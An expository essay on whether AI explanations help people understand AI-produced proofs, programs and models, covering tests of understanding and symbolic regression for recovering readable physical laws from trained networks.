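# Using AI to explain and teach what AI has produced

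## Machine-produced results and what it means to understand one

A machine-produced result is a proof, scientific model, program or recommendation whose content came mainly from an AI system. There are now many such results, and often no person has worked through them. One proposed remedy is to use AI again, either as a translator that restates the result in a form people can read, or as a tutor that teaches it and adapts to what the learner already knows. Experiments can show, at least in part, whether people then understand the result better or only trust it more, but what the experiments measure depends on what counts as understanding.

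Mathematics supplies the most discussed cases. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity: a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand software agents produced it in eighty-eight hours, and that it ran to 166 pages. So far as anyone had said publicly when Gamburd wrote, nobody had read it in full. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November takes up 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

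The other kinds of product are more ordinary, and someone can use each of them without knowing why it works. A scientific model may be a trained network that quickly and accurately computes how a fluid will move without supplying a formula. A developer might ask a coding agent (an AI system that edits a program directly) to add discount rules to a shop's billing software and receive several hundred lines of code that pass every test. A recommendation can be as short as one sentence, such as advice to a physician to send a patient for a scan.

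### Networks, language models and Lean

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. It takes numbers that represent the input and multiplies and adds them in layer after layer to produce numbers that represent an answer. Training adjusts the multipliers, called parameters, until the answers are good. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with each input while the parameters stay fixed. Any regularity the network uses is somewhere in these numbers, but nobody wrote it down as a rule. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, describes the rules of such systems as spread across the parameters and impossible to state explicitly. "Impossible" is a little too strong, since researchers can sometimes recover a rule with effort.

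A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict how a text continues. It writes by predicting a small piece of text, adding it to what is already there, and predicting again. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, illustrates this in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (2026). He describes a person locked in a box who receives a slip of paper, guesses what comes next, has their memory wiped, and receives another slip. At the end, someone shows them the essay they have written. A language model produces an explanation of a result in the same way. The explanation is new text about the result and may not match it.

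Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. To produce a formal proof, an author states a theorem, writes out the proof in full detail, and runs a checker that rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Because Lean can also be seen as a programming language, Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that what researchers learned about how people understand programs will carry over to proofs. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as typed, so people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians issued in June 2026, warns of plausible but unreliable arguments from automated systems, including formalizations.

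Lean also matters for training because, as Avigad notes, a proof checker gives a clear signal of success, so a system can practise without a human judge. But Gamburd concludes that nothing in this kind of training favours a legible proof over an illegible one.

### Checked, readable, explained, understood

People often confuse four things that can be true of a result. It may be checked, meaning that a person or a computer has confirmed it is correct. It may be readable, meaning that a suitably prepared person could follow it. Someone may have explained it to a particular person, and that person may understand it.

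You can square 35 by multiplying the 3 by the next number up, 4, and writing 25 after the product, which gives 1225. Suppose a computer has tried this trick on every number below a million that ends in 5 and confirmed each answer by ordinary multiplication. The record of the check is a hundred thousand lines of arithmetic, and nobody would learn anything from reading it.

An AI translator might replace the record with one line of algebra:

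(10n + 5)² = 100n(n + 1) + 25

This is readable and covers every case at once, but it doesn't help a ten-year-old who has never seen algebra. So a teacher goes through the example with the child. The square of 35 is 30 × 30, plus 30 × 5 twice, plus 25. The two 30 × 5 terms add up to 30 × 10, which turns 30 × 30 into 30 × 40. The child agrees with every step and then squares 85 correctly.

One way to test whether the child understands the trick is to ask for 43 × 47. The trick as stated does not apply, but the reason behind it does, because 3 and 7 also add up to 10. So 4 × 5 gives 20, 3 × 7 gives 21, and the answer is 2021. A child who sees this has extended the result. With 41 × 49, the same method seems to give 209, which is far too small. A child who works out that the 9 must fill two places, giving 2009, has repaired the method. A child who can do neither has learned only the procedure,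 despite hearing a good explanation.

The four do not always come in this order. A readable argument can be wrong, and understanding can come before a check. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that he knew was true from the moment he thought of it, but he balked at writing out the hundreds of pages of necessary details.

Real cases fit these distinctions fairly well. The September proof was checked but not read, though at 166 pages it is presumably readable. Gamburd expects that some proofs will soon be too long for a human to read in a lifetime. As a contrast, he cites earlier work on singular fluid flows by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also had machine help. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call, but most AI proofs have not been explained in this way. *AI has its own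 style in mathematical proving* (2026) collects complaints from mathematicians that these proofs dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao speaks of 100,000-line proofs that no one understands, possibly not even the people who typed the prompts.

### Understanding as ability

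Philosophers of mathematics have mostly asked what justifies a claim to know something. Avigad, a logician and philosopher, asks what people get from a proof beyond knowing that the theorem is true. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, find no fault, and still feel that the steps follow one another arbitrarily. Avigad starts from this common experience and illustrates it with a passage from Henri Poincaré.

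Avigad's own example concerns sums of two squares. Since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², both numbers are of this kind, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, and a line of school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out both sides, but this doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. A second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two norms is also a norm, which proves the theorem.

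Both proofs are correct and short, but the second lets a reader do more. With the square root of −2 in place of i, the same reasoning shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. Someone who knew only the first identity would have to guess a new one.

Avigad holds that understanding consists in having abilities that let someone reason successfully. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis, and a colleague asks what that means, the teacher will list problems the student can solve and theorems the student can apply. Similarly, understanding the concept of a group (a basic structure in algebra) means having a set of abilities, such as recognising groups, telling different types apart and using theorems about them. This set has no sharp boundary, so any test can only sample from it. Avigad accepts the vagueness because ordinary talk about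 understanding is vague in the same way.

One objection comes from research on education, which often separates procedural knowledge (being able to carry out a calculation) from conceptual knowledge (whatever lets a student handle a new kind of problem). On that view, abilities are only signs of an understanding that lies deeper. Avigad replies that a rich enough description of abilities, including high-level ones like seeing an analogy between two fields, can account for the deeper part as well. The dispute matters less in practice, because both sides would judge understanding by how someone handles an unfamiliar case.

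In what follows, understanding a result means being able to predict, apply, repair or extend it without help. The definition excludes help because a test taken with the explanation still on the screen, or the AI still answering questions, measures the person and the machine together. Avigad's account also applies to machines, since it leaves open whether the abilities belong to a student, a neural network or a whole research community. An AI system may well understand its own proof in this sense, whether or not any person does.

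People disagree about how much that should worry anyone. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight, so a certificate nobody can follow does not qualify. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) takes a similarly strong position, arguing that a perfectly sound AI proof has value only insofar as it stimulates human mathematicians. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages. That is true, and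 it shows that people need not understand everything they use, but it is a weaker defence of results that nobody understands, because there was nearly always someone who could explain the older theorems.

### Where the idea of a bridge came from

The hope of closing this gap through better explanation predates the machines that widened it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician Thurston (1994) started from the question of how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics", rather than how they prove theorems. One of the essay's examples was the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours suffice for any map. Thurston thought the controversy over it arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about correctness.

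*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) makes a roughly economic argument about research in general, including machine learning. Getting an idea from one person's head into another's takes effort, which the paper calls interpretive labour, and either the explainer or the reader has to supply it. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, each writes one explanation but has to understand N − 1 others. The effort per person is then roughly a + bN, where a is the effort put into explaining and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's explanation. As the field grows, the second term dominates. The paper calls the labour that explainers leave undone research debt.

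Their remedy was distillation, which means reworking an idea with new notation, pictures and abstractions until it is easy to grasp. They warned that this can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery, and that a field cannot hand the work to "less skilled non-experts". Some results have gone decades without it. Sanderson mentions the mathematician Timothy Chow, who wrote of an "unsolved expository problem" with forcing, a technique for showing that certain statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. The proofs were correct but lacked a satisfying explanation of why they work.

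Capable AI seems to remove the obstacle that Olah and Carter described. If distilling a result takes the same skill as discovering it, a system that made the discovery might have that skill, and its labour is cheap. It can also write a different explanation for each reader, which no textbook author can do. But while AI pushes a, the effort of explaining, towards zero, it also raises the number of results that people would need to follow. Unless b, the effort of understanding, falls a great deal, readers end up further behind than before.

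### Two expectations

Sanderson used to think that AI would prove the theorems and leave the explaining to people, but by 2026 expected AI to explain better than most humans. Sanderson argues that those who find new ideas are often the clearest writers about them, citing Einstein, Claude Shannon and Richard Feynman. This evidence is thin because it concerns a handful of exceptional people, and Sanderson concedes that students often meet experts who teach badly. In the other response published by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving and stay bad at explaining. Some mathematicians already rely on it for both. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. Idrissi also has two or three other models attack any promising argument before reading it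 critically. Idrissi's own reading is still necessary because the models' errors are not independent.

The opposite expectation is that people will get used to accepting fluent explanations and will understand less, even if the explanations are good. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a person can now produce correct mathematics without the struggle that normally builds understanding, and that the result may look exactly like the work of someone who understands. Wrong explanations add the danger of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output even when it is mistaken. Experimenters have studied over-reliance mostly with recommendations.

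In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences of those differences, and stared at them. He got nowhere near a proof, but when a course reached difference sequences years later, he understood them much better for having played with them. A good explanation on the first afternoon might have saved him that time, but it might also have deprived him of the playing that later helped him understand.

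Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI systems will soon be far better than humans at most or all of mathematics. Litt argues that human understanding can deepen even as new results depend on it less, but also regards a future in which it stalls as plausibly the default. In Litt's view, the outcome depends on whether academic mathematics changes its institutions.

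## Testing whether a person has understood

Experimenters can settle some of the factual disagreements over AI explanations by comparing people who read an explanation with people who did not. They can choose from many tests, but the ones that are easiest to run mostly give the weakest evidence of understanding.

Suppose a shop owner has a coding agent add discount rules to the billing software. The new program takes 10% off any basket of £100 or more and then subtracts a £5 coupon, so a £120 basket comes to £103. An AI translator writes a one-page explanation of the code, and the owner reads it.

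### Asking people what they understood

The quickest test is to ask the owner whether they understand. Researchers usually ask people to rate statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a 7-point scale and statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations." In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of charts about AI models raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26 among 128 participants. Participants with a master's degree or more gained about as much perceived understanding as the rest. These gains may not reflect learning, because people who had learned nothing could have given the same ratings.

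Psychologists have long known that such ratings run high. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Their participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used a crossbow to show what people at levels 1, 4 and 7 could explain. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

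People lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate from two of the original studies that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). People overestimated themselves less on film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2010) adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may get only one or two components right.

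Some of the drop may be regression to the mean. People who happen to rate themselves too high the first time tend to land nearer the average the second time, whatever they do in between. When Wilson's participants returned after a week, their ratings had partly stayed down, and explaining again lowered them again, which regression alone would not predict. But Wilson also describes an experiment by Meyers and colleagues in which some people only copied out an explanation. Their ratings fell too, though by less, so the effort of explaining probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

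A lower rating also shows only that a person's opinion of their own understanding has changed. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three studies with 607 participants. Trained judges also scored each written explanation on the same 7-point scale, so the researchers could compare what people thought they knew with what they wrote.

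AI may well make the problem worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to pair a phone with it. People also feel they understand more when they hear that somebody else understands. Wilson cites an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which participants rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher if they read that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. An owner whose AI will explain the billing code at any moment is in much the same position. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to obtain. Expertise may not help much, since Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates overestimate their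 ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones such as WiFi.

Recall is a somewhat better measure, because answers can be checked. In the survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could pick out the accepted definition and explanation from three options each. Still, a person can pass a recall test from memory alone. The shop owner might recite "10% off baskets of £100 or more, then £5 off" without having worked out what happens to a basket of £102.

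### Predicting what the system will do

A more demanding test is to show the owner baskets that did not appear in the explanation and ask what the program will charge. The score is the share of unseen cases on which the person's answer equals the system's:

A = (unseen cases where the person's answer equals the system's) ÷ (all unseen cases)

Some people would do well without any explanation, so A means little by itself. Experimenters need a control group that studies the same program and the same examples but gets no explanation:

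Effect of the explanation = A (explanation group) − A (control group)

If readers of the explanation correctly predict the program's price for 30 of 40 baskets and the control group does so for 24, the effect is 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points. Predictions are always scored against the system's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the program has a bug, an owner who expects the correct price every time has not understood the program.

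Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one of the first careful tests of this kind, with 32 students and two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or not, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the basic version, students studied 16 examples of a network's answers and predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Of the five explanation methods, LIME, which approximates a network's behaviour around one case with a short weighted list of features, produced the clearest gain. It raised students' accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, give or take 9. A combination of methods raised it by 0.3 points, give or take 10, so the true effect could have been a useful gain or a real loss.

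Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, but the students also saw the examples a second time, which might have helped by itself. A control group that studies the examples twice without the explanations would show whether it did.

People can predict well just by spotting patterns. After seeing enough receipts, the owner could guess most prices without knowing how the code calculates them. Predicting the effect of a change to the code is harder. Suppose a developer swaps the two steps, so that the program subtracts the coupon before it checks for the discount. A £120 basket now costs £103.50 instead of £103, and larger baskets also cost 50p more. But the coupon takes a £102 basket down to £97, which no longer qualifies for the discount, so the customer pays £97 instead of £86.80. An owner who predicts that the £102 basket will lose its discount knows how the steps interact.

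Experimenters more often change the input than the mechanism and ask people to predict the new output, a task they call counterfactual simulation. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its classification of an altered version, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words changed. One explanation method had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive classification, which doesn't help with a version that lacks the word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. A correct answer covers only one change, and the same student might fail on another.

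### Finding errors, extending the result and teaching it

An experimenter can also plant an error in the explanation and see who finds it. For the billing program, the error might be that a £102 basket with a coupon gets no percentage discount. Anyone who has followed the order of the steps should notice the mistake. Readers often miss such errors. Keil cites experiments from the 1980s in which students thought they had deeply understood a passage but had overlooked outright contradictions in it.

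A sharp proofreader, however, may catch an inconsistent number without understanding the rest. A suspicious reader can also flag everything, so the test needs correct passages too, with a penalty for false alarms. Researchers use a similar test to study programmers. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) lists finding and correcting defects among the ways to measure code comprehension, along with describing what code does and suggesting better names for functions. A quiz on one's own code could use any of these tasks.

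Extending the result without help is an even closer test of understanding in the sense of ability. Suppose the owner now has to set a rule for refunds, which the explanation doesn't cover. A customer who paid £103 for a £120 basket returns an item priced at £30. The remaining £90 of goods would not have earned the discount and would have cost £85 with the coupon. If the owner wants the customer to end up paying that amount, the refund is £18, although £27, which is 90% of the item's price, looks right.

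Performance on such tasks depends heavily on talent and previous knowledge. An experienced programmer might work out the refund from the code alone, so the control group matters as much as before. Good extension tasks also take a long time to write and mark. Experimenters can usually give each person only a few, and a score based on two or three tasks is unreliable.

Teaching the result to someone else can demand even more, because a learner asks questions that the teacher did not prepare for. Terence Tao's rule about being able to give an expert-level talk on a result draws on this idea. So does the rule at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, that authors must explain their 2027 submissions on video. But a rehearsed talk or a video may involve no unexpected questions, and a fluent speaker can pass on a mistake convincingly. Testing the learner afterwards on new cases is stricter,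 although the score then depends partly on how quick the learner is.

### Felt and tested understanding after AI explanations

Few experiments measure both how confident people feel and how well they perform. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured both in 28 participants. The researchers told participants that a "robot", actually the language model GPT-4, had answered a yes/no question. Participants predicted its answer to a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then repeated both steps with the robot's explanation of its original answer in view. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would get about half right.

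The gain in accuracy is about fifteen answers in 700, which could be chance. Human accuracy rose on five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed level on one and fell on another, so Hong and Roth seem to overstate the human result when they write that the explanations consistently improved accuracy for both humans and AI judges. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the robot would judge police work dangerous.

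Older studies had similar results. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the ratings had no detectable relation to accuracy. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The students rated the combined explanations among the best, though these did not clearly help. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites work in which people drew inaccurate conclusions even from highly comprehensible explanations.

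GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explain themselves better, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and then used other AI models as the predictors. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

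### A design with numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI explanations help people understand programs like the shop's. The researcher assigns 126 people at random to two groups of 63. Everyone studies the program and 20 sample receipts for half an hour, and one group also has the AI explanation during that time. The researcher then takes all the material away and asks each person what percentage of new cases they expect to get right. Asking in this form puts the self-rating on the same scale as the score, so that one can subtract them:

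False confidence = expected score − actual score

Everyone then takes a transfer test, which covers unseen cases without the explanation at hand. They return two weeks later, state a new expectation, and take a second test of equal difficulty. The results below are invented.

| | No explanation | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, at once | 55 | 80 |
| Actual score, at once | 50 | 60 |
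| False confidence, at once | 5 | 20 |
| Expected score, two weeks later | 50 | 74 |
| Actual score, two weeks later | 46 | 48 |
| False confidence, two weeks later | 4 | 26 |

A researcher who collected only self-ratings would report a 25-point gain from the explanation. The gain is 10 points on the immediate test and 2 on the later one. By the later test, the people who read the explanation know hardly more than the others but expect to do much better, and they are the most likely to change the billing code without asking anyone.

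The group size comes from a standard calculation. If d is the effect the researcher hopes to detect, in SD, then each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD takes 63 people per group, 0.8 SD takes 25, and 0.2 SD takes 393. Gaviria and Corredor cite a similar calculation, which gave 64 people per condition for the illusion's 0.49 SD. If one in five people fails to return after two weeks, the researcher has to start with 79 per group to finish with 63.

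Suppose individual scores in the invented example have an SD of 20 points. The immediate gain of 10 points is then 0.5 SD, and the margin of error on the gap between the groups is about 7 points either way. So the explanation probably helped at first, by between 3 and 17 points. The gap of 2 points two weeks later could be anything from a loss of 5 to a gain of 9, so the benefit may have vanished or most of it may remain. Reliably detecting a true effect of 2 points would take about 1,570 people per group.

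Many studies are much smaller than this. With 20 people per group, a researcher would miss a true effect of 0.5 SD about two times in three, so finding no effect is very weak evidence that the explanation does nothing. The measured difference between the groups would also have to reach about 0.62 SD to be statistically significant, so any study that detects a true effect of 0.5 SD will overstate it.

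### How the test itself can fail

People can score well on a badly chosen set of questions without understanding anything. The film-review network in Hase and Bansal's study was right about 81% of the time, so a student who ignored it and just judged the reviews correctly would have predicted its answer in about four cases out of five. Hase and Bansal prevented this by including equal numbers of cases where the network was right and where it was wrong. Some of Hong and Roth's questions were too easy for an explanation to improve scores much. When the follow-up question differed from the original only in a word such as "some" or "all", participants predicted 82% of the robot's answers correctly before seeing any explanation, often by assuming that it would repeat itself.

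Leaving out hard cases also inflates scores. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures precision only on cases where the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation that applies to very few cases can still score highly. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every case.

In many experiments, the explanation stays in view during the test, so any gain may disappear when it is removed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual protocol, in which the predictor answers the same question without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth also used this protocol. One of Hase and Bansal's methods, which compared each case with a similar known one, raised accuracy by about 9.5 points when students had the explanation beside them. It produced no gain when they had to work from memory, and some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.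 Help from an AI during a task raises the same problem. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI assistants cut the time students needed for software tasks but did not improve their understanding of the code.

Open answers need a grader, and using the AI that wrote the explanation is risky. One owner might copy the AI's sentence, "the threshold is evaluated prior to coupon application", while another writes "check for £100 first, then take off the fiver". The second answer is better evidence of understanding, but an AI grader may give the first a higher mark because it matches the AI's wording. Researchers can check for this by submitting answers that keep the AI's phrases but reverse the facts. They can avoid the problem by asking for numbers, such as the price of a basket, or by training human judges, as Körner and colleagues did, and not telling them who read the explanation.

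AI models' results on these tests can differ greatly from people's, so using models in place of people to save money can be misleading. Hong and Roth tested AI judges alongside human participants. On average, the explanations raised the AI judges' accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the judge and the type of explanation, but raised the humans' accuracy by only 2 points. On the items that both answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the humans only about 60% of the time.

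## Extracting laws people can read from trained scientific models

A short formula is much easier to use without help than a trained network that only gives predictions. Someone who knows that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can work out a new case by hand and notice when an answer looks wrong. Researchers therefore use symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a set of data or approximate a trained network.

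### Getting a formula out of a network

A symbolic regression program starts with random formulas made of variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the ones that fit the data well for their length, changes some of their symbols or swaps pieces between two formulas, adjusts the constants, and repeats. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method handles a few variables but not a system of a hundred moving particles.

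Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) got round this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* by training a network first and then looking for formulas. They simulated four or eight particles interacting through known forces, so they could check any formula they found.

The model is a graph network, which treats each particle as a point and each pair of particles as a link. For every link, a small network takes the positions, masses and charges of the two particles and computes a list of numbers called a message. The model adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network turns the sum into a predicted acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, each neighbour exerts a force on a particle, and the sum of the forces divided by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. But training scores only the predicted accelerations,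 so it doesn't explicitly require the messages to be forces.

A message of 100 numbers leaves plenty of room to spread the information about a force in some unreadable way. So the researchers added a penalty for large messages to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = error in the accelerations + 0.01 × average size of the message numbers

If a number hardly improves the predictions, its penalty now outweighs the improvement, so training pushes it towards zero. For particles moving in a plane, two numbers per message should remain nonzero, because a force in a plane has two components.

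We can expect the surviving numbers to be forces because the program adds messages together before using them, and real accelerations depend on the sum of the forces. If each message has as many numbers as the force has components, the two sums can agree whatever the neighbours are doing only if each number is a fixed mixture of the force components. For example, the first number might be 0.6 times the horizontal component plus 1.4 times the vertical one.

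The researchers then recorded what went into the message network and what came out, and ran symbolic regression on those records. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, they got

message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) × m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are differences in position, m₂ is the mass of the other particle and r is the distance. Dividing Δx by r³ gives one component of an inverse-square force, so a physicist can recognise the law with two of its components mixed together. A reader who had never met the law would find this harder. Finally, the researchers put the formulas back into the model in place of the small networks and readjusted the constants to the data.

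Splitting the problem makes the search feasible. If there are a billion candidate formulas for the message and another billion for the step after it, a direct search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, but separate searches cover only two billion formulas in total.

Forcing the messages to be compact was essential. Cranmer and colleagues measured how well the messages matched the true forces with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. Without restriction, R² was never above 0.036. With the penalty, it was at least 0.977 in six of the eight simulated systems, but below 0.005 in the two with electric charges. Allowing only two or three numbers per message gave an R² of at least 0.947 in all eight, but it requires knowing in advance how many numbers are needed to describe the force. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) instead removed the least active message numbers step by step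 during training. This recovered the right form for all four forces they tried, apart from a few stray constants and missing components. The formula search took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max chip.

### Choosing among the formulas

The search produces a list of formulas, with the best one found at each level of complexity. Complexity is usually the number of symbols, counting variables, constants and operations. Longer formulas on the list fit better, so choosing by error alone would always favour the longest. The usual score is the fall in the logarithm of the error for each added unit of complexity:

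score = ln(previous error ÷ new error) ÷ (new complexity − previous complexity)

In the invented example below, a and b are constants, and r² counts as r × r.

| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/r | 3 | 0.20 | – |
| am/r² | 7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| am/r² + sin(br) | 12 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

Going from the first formula to the second cuts the error twentyfold. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and dividing that by the four added symbols gives a score of 0.75. The third formula reduces the error by only a tenth and needs five more symbols, so it scores 0.02. The program keeps the second formula. The sine term in the third may well be fitting noise.

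In real lists, the best formula can be less obvious. For one message about an inverse-square force, Tan and colleagues report errors of 0.0513, 0.0260, 0.0128 and 0.0125 at complexities 14, 16, 18 and 20. The last three formulas score about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.01. The formula at 18 scores highest, but only slightly above the one at 16, which has twice the error. The result also depends on how one counts complexity, and Tan and colleagues chose to count an exponential or a logarithm as three units. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recommend treating the list as a set of candidates for a scientist to test further.

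The winning formula also lacked the mass of the particle being pulled, which Newton's law of gravitation includes, because the messages represented accelerations instead of forces. Both versions predict exactly the same motion, so data on the motion could not distinguish between them.

A formula can also fit the data well but be too long for a reader to understand. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) attribute this to searching for the whole law in one step. Their program builds a chain of smaller formulas, each with a physical meaning, and can retrace the path from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation. They also used it to improve existing scaling laws for heat convection, flow in pipes and the interaction of lasers with metal.

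### Newton's law, dark matter and dusty plasma

Lemos and colleagues studied the solar system instead of simulated particles. They took the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from a NASA database, trained a graph network on 30 years of this data, and kept three more years for testing. They gave each body one adjustable number to stand in for its mass, which they withheld from the network.

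The program tried more than a hundred million formulas for the force between two bodies, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

The result is less of a rediscovery than it sounds. The researchers built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and trained the network on randomly rotated copies of the data so that direction would not matter. The network then had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance. The data from NASA's database were also cleaner than anything Newton had, because astronomers computed them by fitting the known laws of motion to observations. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge the built-in assumptions and argue that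 nobody can discover a theory without some.

Cranmer and colleagues had already tried their method where nobody knew the formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. Using 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe, they obtained

excess density ≈ C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where M is the halo's own mass, the Cs are constants, and e is a sum over neighbouring halos in which heavier and closer ones count for more. Its average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

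They then hid the fifth of the halos with the highest excess density and repeated the procedure on the rest. The search found the same form of equation. On the halos used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the hidden ones, the network's error rose to 0.142 but the formula's only to 0.089. The formula is presumably too rigid to fit the quirks of the training data, so it is less accurate than the network on familiar cases but more accurate on new ones. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why close and heavy neighbours matter most, but they left other parts of the formula for later study.

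*Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) is the best example of new physics from a laboratory. The researchers studied a dusty plasma, which is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles suspended in it. They floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, above an electrode and tracked them in three dimensions. Three small networks learned the force between each pair of particles, the force from the surroundings and the drag of the gas. Together, the networks predicted the particles' accelerations in unseen data with an R² above 0.99 in all five experiments.

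A high R² shows only that the three parts add up correctly, and an error in one part could cancel an error in another. So Yu and colleagues calculated each particle's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the forces between particles. The two estimates agreed closely.

Some of the findings confirmed existing theory. Ions stream past each particle and leave a positively charged wake underneath it, which attracts any particle below. Two particles at different heights therefore exert unequal forces on each other, and at the shortest distance the force on the upper particle was about twice the force on the lower one.

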